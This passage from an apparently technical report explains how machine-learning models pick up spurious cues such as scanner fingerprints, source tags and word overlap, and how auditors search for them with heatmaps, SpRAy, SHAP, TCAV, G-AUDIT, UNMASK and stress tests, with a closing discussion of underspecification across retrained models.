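Li and colleagues' criterion is a reasonable test of whether a feature captures something important about an object. But it doesn't refute the finding that matters for spurious correlations, that ordinary classifiers can find patterns in tiny, meaningless-looking alterations and use them to classify real photographs correctly. It is no longer reasonable to claim that such patterns explain all adversarial examples, or that removing them from the data makes a model secure. The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*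 (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate dimensions for, so the features interfere with one another.

### Race and diet in X-rays

The medical experiments used unaltered images. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models to identify patients' recorded race from medical images, which clinical experts can't do. The study is better known by the name of Judy Gichoya, the first author of the 2022 journal version.

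The researchers tried to locate the signal by filtering and degrading the images. Blurring an image should remove a signal carried by fine detail, while a filter that keeps only fine detail should remove one carried by the broad pattern of light and dark. These tests did not locate the signal, which suggests that the information is spread through the image or present in several forms at once. This makes it much harder to remove than a hospital's marking in the corner of an X-ray, which someone can crop out.

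The experiment shows that a diagnostic model could rely on race even if nobody tells it the patient's race and no doctor can see it in the image, though it doesn't show that any model does. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, notes that demographic attributes can also be recovered from the embeddings of radiology models, the lists of numbers they use to represent an image. Developers often build several diagnostic tools on the same embeddings, so this information could be available to all of them.

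Models can predict some seemingly absurd things from X-rays. In a 2024 study, Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for beans as moderate and argues that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding.

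That conclusion doesn't follow. Eating beans doesn't mark the knee, but diet varies with region, age and background, and an X-ray can contain traces of the patient's build or the machine used. Hill and colleagues attribute their result to shortcuts of this kind. If one hospital serves an area where people eat more beans, a network that can recognise the hospital's images can predict bean-eating better than chance without detecting any effect of beans. Networks can also fit chance patterns in random data, as noted in the article, but those patterns would not help with new X-rays.

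The bean result is useful mainly because it is so implausible. If a network had predicted arthritis pain from the same traces with the same accuracy, few people would have questioned it.

### Different fingerprints from the same model of scanner

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, traced such a signal to its physical source. In photoacoustic imaging, a machine sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that the tissue produces as it absorbs the light. They compared four machines of the same model and found that each left its own fingerprint on its images. The machines differed in sensor noise, laser energy at each wavelength and probe membrane. One produced ring-shaped noise and had broken sensors, and in another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

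The researchers then tried to remove the fingerprints from images of 295 people's calves, taken with two of the machines. They corrected the early sensors, filled in data for the broken ones, reduced the ring-shaped noise, averaged over time and aligned the depth of the skin. The images from the two machines then looked much more alike, and the measured statistical dependence between image and machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The dependence between image and disease was about 0.04 before and after, so even the corrected images depended more on the machine than on the patient's health.

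A neural network could still tell perfectly which machine each corrected image came from. Its AUROC was 1.0, which means that it ranked every image from one machine above every image from the other. Guessing would give 0.5. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the network reached an AUROC of 0.98 with data from all the wavelengths used and 0.74 with data from only one. As with the signal for race, cropping out any one part of the image would not remove the signal.

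Bender and colleagues tested whether a diagnostic model would use the fingerprints by training networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means that one machine scanned all the sick people and the other scanned all the healthy people. With equal numbers in each group, a correlation of 0.5 means that one machine scanned 75% of the sick people and 25% of the healthy ones.

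Networks trained at that strength did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, but did steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. They tended to classify people scanned on one machine as diseased and people scanned on the other as healthy. At the maximum correlation, the networks' answers depended entirely on the machine, but bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 62.5% to 37.5%. Small studies can easily end up with a split like that, by chance or because one machine is in a clinic with sicker patients.

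The networks were so easily misled partly because the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUROC was only about 0.77. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour the more available feature. When machine and disease were uncorrelated in the training data, the networks performed about equally well on both machines, although their early layers still encoded which machine had taken the image. A model can therefore encode a cue without the cue much affecting its answers.

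The two machines in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, so some of the difference between them may come from the version rather than the individual machine. All the images also went through the same reconstruction software, and other software might leave weaker traces. But the basic pattern also appeared with a quite different network design.

Using a single machine would not prevent the problem. Sensors wear out, and technicians update software and replace parts. If researchers scan the patients first and the healthy volunteers a year later, the state of the machine will correlate with the disease. A random split would put the same correlation in the test set.

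### Artefacts and real regularities

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks what these signals are. He accepts Ilyas and colleagues' finding that non-robust features help to predict the labels of new images, so they are not just noise in one training set. The features might be real regularities that people lack the acuity to perceive, or that are too spread out across an image for people to grasp. They might also be artefacts, which are patterns produced by the way an instrument or a model processes its input. Buckner argues that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts to distinguish them from real regularities.

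The riddle in his title comes from Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions, yet people expect emeralds first observed after that date to be green. The two worlds compared earlier, which share training data but differ in which feature is core, pose the same problem. People usually solve it by dismissing patterns like "grue" as unnatural, but non-robust features look just as unnatural and still predict the labels of new photographs.

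The line between what people can and can't perceive isn't sharp either. Buckner describes experiments in which people chose the label a computer was most likely to give an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, they guessed correctly more often than chance. However, recognising a plausible answer from a list is much easier than proposing the feature in advance, which someone checking a model would have to do.

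Photoacoustic fingerprints are clearly artefacts, since the researchers could trace some of them to particular broken sensors. Li and colleagues' results suggest that non-robust features are artefacts of a training method, though features that predict the labels of new photographs must also reflect something in the photographs. Tests that fail to locate the signal for race can't settle whether it is an artefact.

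Knowing whether a signal is an artefact or a real property of tissue would still not show whether it is safe to use, because neither a signal's origin nor its visibility determines whether its link to the label is stable. For example, a broken sensor leaves the same streak on every image until someone repairs it, so the streak is an artefact but a perfectly reliable sign of the machine during that time. A real property of tissue may be associated with a disease in one population and not in another.

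People cannot object to a model's use of a signal they cannot see. Someone who learns that a model uses grass to identify cows will immediately think of a cow on a beach, but nobody can think of a similar counterexample for a brightness shift of 0.01 or a sensor that responds slightly too early. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only after a test set has exposed a failure. Common sense may provide an earlier warning if the cue is visible, but the failure may be the first sign that an invisible cue exists.

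## Searching trained models and their data for unknown cues

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which cue to test because they had planted or guessed it. An auditor checking a finished model usually doesn't know which cues to test. The auditor can study how the model responds to its inputs, examine its internal activity, or look for suspicious patterns in its training data. Each kind of search can miss certain cues, and the best way to find out which ones is to try the search on a model whose cues are already known.

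### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a unit with a share of 10 that received contributions of 6 and 2 passes back 7.5 and 2.5. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output score.

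Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to a deep neural network and an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had reported these tags before.

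The researchers then cut the tag out of pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" response and barely affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmaps had suggested what to edit, but the edits are the evidence that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag.

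The tag was fairly easy to find. An auditor who looked at the heatmaps of ten random horse pictures had an 89% chance of seeing the tag at least once. If only 1% of the pictures had contained it, the chance would have been under 10%, and the auditor would have needed about 230 pictures to raise it to 90%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to reduce this work. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps into clusters, so a person needs to inspect only a few from each cluster. SpRAy found four clusters in the horse pictures. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

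The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again tested SpRAy on a known cue. SpRAy also found a new cue in the neural network, whose heatmaps had looked sound when the researchers inspected them by hand for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

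A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but a person still has to work out what the cue was. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to recognise smiles in photographs that all had a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling faces. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, but an auditor would also have to notice that its boldness was the cue. Heatmaps are even less useful when a cue covers the whole image, as a colour cast does, because such a cue overlaps with the object.

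Delzer and Bender also found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with data in which exceptions to the cue were very rare. The second weakness is a problem because models are especially likely to learn a cue that has few exceptions.

### Cues in models trained without labels

Developers often build several tools on one general model that learned from data without task labels, and all of them can inherit the cues it uses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used PubMedCLIP, one such model for medical images, to build a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined 2,597 older scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a more varied public collection. The detector's accuracy was 88.6%, with people with and without COVID-19 weighted equally. On the public collection alone, accuracy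 was 75.2%, and the detector wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the people without it.

To find out why, the researchers used an extension of LRP that scores which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. PubMedCLIP had matched scans of COVID-19 patients by the text printed on them. An auditor who knew each scan's source could have found the poor accuracy by measuring each source separately, but that wouldn't have shown that the model relied on the text. The similarity analysis needs neither the source nor a diagnostic task, so developers could run it before building anything on the model.

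The general image model CLIP similarly matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every test picture lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

They also examined a simple model for finding defects in manufactured goods, which compares each photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of sound products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, but part of the score came from irrelevant background. The researchers separated coarse from fine detail and traced this part to very fine detail. When they replaced the crude routine that shrank the photographs with a better one that smooths such detail away, the share of defective products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. The explanation led them to a realistic failure that the standard test had not revealed. An ordinary heatmap might not have been enough, because the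 cue was a level of detail with no particular location.

### Two Shapley values for the same model

Attribution methods can also disagree about which input matters. Many of them use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Versions of SHAP, the best-known of these methods, differ in how they treat features that are still unknown.

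Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and have mean zero. The task is to explain the output for the input (1, 1).

Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in S are known. With nothing known, it is 0. With x₁ known, or both, it is 1. The two versions disagree about v(x₂):

- The interventional version draws x₁ from its usual distribution and ignores what x₂ reveals about it, so v(x₂) = 0.
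- The conditional version takes into account that x₁ must equal x₂, so v(x₂) = 1.

There are only two possible orders, so the credit for x₁ is ½[v(x₁) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(both) − v(x₂)]. This is 1 in the interventional version, which leaves 0 for x₂, and ½ in the conditional version, which leaves ½ for x₂.

Suppose x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is a cue that will reverse in a new environment. The table compares this model with two others that give the same outputs on all the training data.

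| Model's output | Interventional credit (x₁, x₂) | Conditional credit (x₁, x₂) | Output if the cue reverses, for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

The conditional version gives all three models the same explanation, although one ignores the cue and another uses only the cue. It measures how informative each feature is about the output, which is legitimate but different from measuring how much the model relies on that feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which the conditional version gave large credit to completely irrelevant features.

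The interventional version does distinguish the models, and its credits match reliance in this example. But calculating them requires running the model on combinations such as (1, −1), which never occur in the training data, and a complicated model's outputs for such inputs may be arbitrary.

A feature with a low importance score can still be strongly correlated with the outcome. Suppose A affects an outcome only through B. A model that already has B gains nothing from A, so A can score close to zero. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) reports that Shapley values and other importance measures gave low scores to such variables, for both neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). An auditor looking for cues in a dataset should therefore examine the data directly.

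*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims more broadly that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can use such features differently.

### Why an attribution does not determine reliance

Even with a single input, where there is no credit to divide, an attribution can be misleading. Many methods are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. With one input, the attribution must therefore equal this difference. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. The following models all output 0 at the baseline:

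| How the output changes as the input rises from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Effect of a slight increase or decrease around 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output moves in the same direction |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Rises to 2 at 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 | 1 | Output moves in the opposite direction |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then falls steadily to 0 | 0 | Output moves in the opposite direction |

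(Each model continues in the same way just beyond 1.) When a feature's attribution is 1, the model can show any of the three kinds of local behaviour, and it can rely strongly on a feature whose attribution is 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear here if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

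The theorem implies that, in the worst case, a user who relies on such an attribution to judge whether a model is sensitive to a feature does no better than random guessing. In that case, the share of sensitive models the user identifies and the share of insensitive models the user clears add up to no more than 100%. The result applies to any class of models flexible enough to include certain simple piecewise linear functions, so it covers neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models, for which most attribution methods work.

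The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might still work on the models that people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the effects of small changes to the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as the model's slope at the input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, so the image results are weaker evidence about cues that cover many pixels, such as the horse tag.

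The theorem concerns users who draw a conclusion from the attribution alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their suspicion about the horse classifier by editing pictures, so their finding doesn't contradict the theorem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar direct test, in which the user changes the feature many times and checks whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, n random changes of up to δ will detect a sensitivity of size ε with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five changes to one feature give a 92% chance. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 changes, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Someone still has to choose which features to change, so the test can confirm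 a suspected cue but is much less useful for discovering one.

### Whether explanations alert an unsuspecting user

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models with planted cues. In X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images it had put in other classes changed its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. The figure was below 10% for normal models trained for comparison.

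When the images contained the tag, heatmaps from the models that relied on it highlighted it, but heatmaps from the normal models often did too. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that showed only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. On the hand X-rays, average scores for four attribution methods ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for the models that relied on the tag and from 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal ones. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance. None of the four methods reliably detected the blur.

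An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by comparing heatmaps from the two kinds of model on untagged images, and concluded that the heatmaps gave no useful warning. The heatmaps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which the paper classes as weak. But an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison, and a difference wouldn't show which model was faulty. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from the two kinds of model, and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

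The study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and left the other unwarned. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

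- heatmaps from SmoothGrad, an attribution method;
- scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model's answer depends on concepts that the user has defined;
- the training images with the most influence on the answer.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Relying model, unwarned | Relying model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
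| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on the spurious cue. Among unwarned participants, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. The warning also had a drawback, because it lowered the normal model's rating in two of the four conditions.

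These participants judged the model only from the explanations they were given, whereas a careful auditor could investigate a strange heatmap further by editing the input. The study is therefore better evidence of how well explanations work as a quick safety check than of how useful they are in a longer investigation.

### Searching a model's internal features

To use TCAV, an auditor collects images with and without a concept, such as a hospital tag, and records the activity they produce in one layer of the model. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept, and TCAV measures how the model's answer changes as the activity moves in that direction.

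Delzer and Bender point out that all the images should usually come from one class. If the tagged images mostly show sick people and the untagged ones healthy people, the direction will represent a mixture of the tag and the disease.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the cues they had planted, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. When they left the planted cue off the list, the scores for the remaining concepts didn't indicate a problem.

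An auditor can use SpRAy to search a model's internal activity without a list of concepts, by clustering relevance scores for units in a deeper layer instead of pixel heatmaps. This can separate strategies that look alike in pixel heatmaps, because deeper layers often represent texture and colour in different units even when the two overlap in the image.

Sparse autoencoders also let an auditor search without naming concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. The auditor can look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly, guess what it represents, and switch it off to see whether the model's answers change. Switching it off matters because a model can encode a cue without using it, as the photoacoustic networks did when machine and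 disease were uncorrelated in training.

This search can miss a cue that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct or spreads over many features with small individual effects. It also depends on a person recognising what a feature represents. That would be easy for a feature that responds to grass, but hard for one that responds to a brightness shift of 0.01, because the pictures that activate it would seem to have nothing in common.

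### Ranking risky attributes in the data

An auditor can also search the data before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan, on utility and detectability. Utility is how strongly the attribute is associated with the label, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely cue only if it scores high on both. For example, a model can't use the clinic as a cue if the images contain no trace of it, and using it would help little if illness is equally common at every clinic. Utility and detectability are close to what Hermann and colleagues call predictivity and availability.

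Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, with the task of separating malignant from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

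The riskiest attributes have nothing to do with the patient. Although all the pictures were resized and cropped to the same dimensions, a network could still infer their original height and width, which probably indicate the camera or the clinic.

In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading. Missing values can become cues because hospitals differ in which tests they order. In two of the three tasks involving stigmatising language in doctors' notes, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

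G-AUDIT measures the opportunity for a model to rely on an attribute, but a particular model may not do so. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial, fully detectable attribute with the same utility as the riskiest real ones. In the worst case, the AUROC fell by about 0.2, a large drop. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), drew on hundreds of trained models and reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased them.

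Unlike a person reading heatmaps, G-AUDIT doesn't need the cue to be visible. If a hospital records which machine took each scan, the method can flag the machine even if nobody can see the traces it leaves in the images. It can't flag anything that nobody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would automatically have found known cues such as watermarks and chest drains in X-rays, which would require the dataset to have a column for them. The horse photographs would likewise have needed a column for source tags, which someone would have thought to add only if they already suspected the cue.

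### Cues written as executable rules

UNMASK, the method for text by Ravuru and Srivastava described earlier, generates its own list of possible cues. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a rule that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".
2. A program runs the rules on the data. It keeps those with a statistically significant link to a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
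3. The trained classifier is run on examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the usual one. A rule stays on the list only if the classifier still favours the usual label unusually often.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of examples to test whether the classifier relies on it.

The repeat test in the second step helps screen out rules that pass by chance. If 1,000 useless rules each had a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 would pass the first test, but only two or three would pass both. The rules also make the edits easier to check, because the program can rerun the rule to confirm that the pattern is gone. A second language model checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

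Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which cues in MNLI each one uses. UNMASK recovered the best-known cues, negation and the number of words the two sentences share. This is a useful check, but MNLI's flaws are so widely discussed that the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Recovering these cues is therefore weaker evidence that the method can find cues nobody has described.

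The results also show that the strength of a correlation poorly predicts whether a model relies on it. One rule matched examples with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were about ten times higher in these examples, but neither classifier relied on the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava used sentiment classifiers to check whether the method raises false alarms. The statistical step found ten predictive word patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, and they had enough examples to test five in one and eight in the other. None of those tested affected the classifiers. They had expected this, since a word like "terrible" predicts a bad review because of what it means. A classifier that understands the rest of the review should give the same answer when the edit replaces the word with another criticism. They tested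 only one BERT model per collection, each trained once, and nobody had independently established that the classifiers were free of cues.

On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, UNMASK found terms for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, without seeing their annotations. It missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the individual words most associated with toxicity returned only insults in its top ten, so the language model's proposals added identity terms that this list lacked.

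UNMASK can find only cues that a rule over the text can express, so it misses many differences of topic and style. It also misses any pattern that the language model doesn't propose. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed the statistical tests. The search cannot show whether that part contains no surface cues or contains cues that the rules could not express.

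## Whether ordinary test scores predict behaviour under stress

When a search for spurious cues finds nothing, an operator may rely on the model's record of accurate predictions. That record is good evidence about conditions like those in the data, but even a record with no errors is weak evidence about combinations of inputs that the data never contained.

### Inputs that always move together

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in normal times, as the daily price changes of two bonds might be if investors treat them as interchangeable. The three models from the earlier comparison of Shapley values output x₁, x₂ and their average. They agree on all past data, so they get the same score on any held-out sample of those data. If a crisis then moves the bond prices in opposite directions, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3, the models output 3, −3 and 0.

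Other models that fit the past data equally well could differ much more in the crisis. Any model of the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ matches the past data and outputs 3(2w − 1) in the crisis, which is 57 if w is 10.

Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, and the small differences between them give some evidence of which one affects the outcome, but it can take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ differs from x₁ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model that uses x₁ then has a mean squared error of 1, compared with 1.0025 for the model that uses x₂. A test needs about 6,400 examples before this difference is twice its standard error. With one example per trading day, that is about 25 years of data. If x₂ differs from x₁ with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the test needs 160,000 examples, or about 640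 years.

### The cost of testing blind

A stress test deliberately changes certain conditions to see how a model responds. In the example, an auditor can simply raise x₁ by 1 and leave x₂ alone, which raises the three outputs by different amounts (1, 0 and 0.5). For a model with 200 inputs, 200 such tests would be enough if the effects of the inputs simply added up.

Ordinary test scores often don't predict how a neural network will behave under stress. Suppose a model outputs the median of three inputs that normally move together. Changing any one of them has no effect because the other two still agree, so if you tested one input at a time, the model would seem to ignore all three. The output moves only when two of them change in the same direction. With the median of five inputs, three have to change.

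With 200 inputs, there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples to disturb. Only 3 of the pairs would expose the median of three, and only 10 of the triples would expose the median of five. If the auditor tries both raising and lowering each input, using only one size of change, there are 79,600 tests for pairs and about 10.5 million for triples.

A computer can run millions of tests on a small model by changing its inputs, but someone still has to judge the results. A good model should respond to many of these changes, so an auditor can identify a fault only by knowing what the right response would have been. Many of the altered inputs would also be combinations that could never occur. A useful stress test therefore starts from a hypothesis about which inputs matter and how the correlations between them might change. Attribution methods can suggest a hypothesis, though they tend to disagree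 about correlated inputs, which are the ones the test needs to examine.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave differently when conditions change.

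In this report's first worked example, the most accurate model had to use the cue, so every training run should go wrong in the same way. In an underspecified problem, a model that relies on core features can score as well as one that relies on a cue. The developer may get either one depending on the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

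D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from the case counts. The pairs of values below all imply the same early growth. The last column uses the model's formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

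| β | D (days) | Early growth rate per day | R | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 48% |

In the researchers' simulation, the predicted peak depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start, and some predictions were orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

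D'Amour and colleagues also studied genetic risk scores, which add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Some variants almost always occur together, so researchers sort them into groups and keep one from each. Using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from the groups. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between accuracy for British and non-British participants was only 0.135, so a score's results for British participants were almost no help in choosing one for non-British participants. The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British test data but no better on the non-British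 data.

A theoretical analysis in the same paper suggests that stress-test results for one model may not hold for its replacement. It compares simplified neural networks with the same in-distribution error but different random first layers. A small input shift designed to hurt one network roughly tripled that network's error but barely affected the other's. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed may therefore need to repeat the stress tests, even if the ordinary test score hasn't changed.

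To look for underspecification in larger networks, D'Amour and colleagues retrained each network several times, changing only a small detail such as the random seed. They confirmed that the versions had nearly the same ordinary test score. For example, 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored 75.9% on ImageNet, give or take about 0.1 points. They then ran stress tests that compared subgroups, used shifted data or altered single inputs. They report evidence of underspecification in every field they examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

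Retraining a model and comparing the versions can reveal reliance on a spurious cue only if that reliance differs between runs. If every run learns the same cue, the versions will also agree in the stress test, and their agreement will look like robustness.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much the random seed can affect a language model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

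The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make crude rules fail. One such rule is that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all of the second's words. This rule fails when the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Test | Least accurate run | Most accurate run |
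|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs on which the word-overlap rule fails | 5% | 55% |
| Those with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |

On MNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, so they would have looked almost interchangeable even in a detailed comparison of their answers. Their answers also agreed reasonably well on five of the six main categories in HANS, so an auditor would have had to test the sixth to see the difference.

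No run did well on the swapped sentences, since even the highest score, 66%, is only modestly above chance. The seed seems to have determined how heavily a model relied on word overlap, not whether it mastered sentence structure.

Later research suggests that these models had learned different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models, one that used sentence structure and one that mostly matched words. Each group's weights lie in a separate region of low error.

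Choosing the run with the best ordinary score would probably not solve the problem, because small differences between runs may be luck. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The 15% of runs that scored best on one held-out sample beat the average by only 0.09 points on a second sample from the same source. The larger version's scores on the two samples agreed more closely, because some of its runs really were worse than others.

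BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026. Training a frontier model from scratch 100 times would cost far too much, so comparable evidence for such models is hard to get.

### Similar predictions, different explanations

In the Bank of England staff working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that make similar predictions also use similar inputs. They trained many neural networks on the same data, with small changes to settings such as the seed and the number of units, and compared the networks' predictions and SHAP values.

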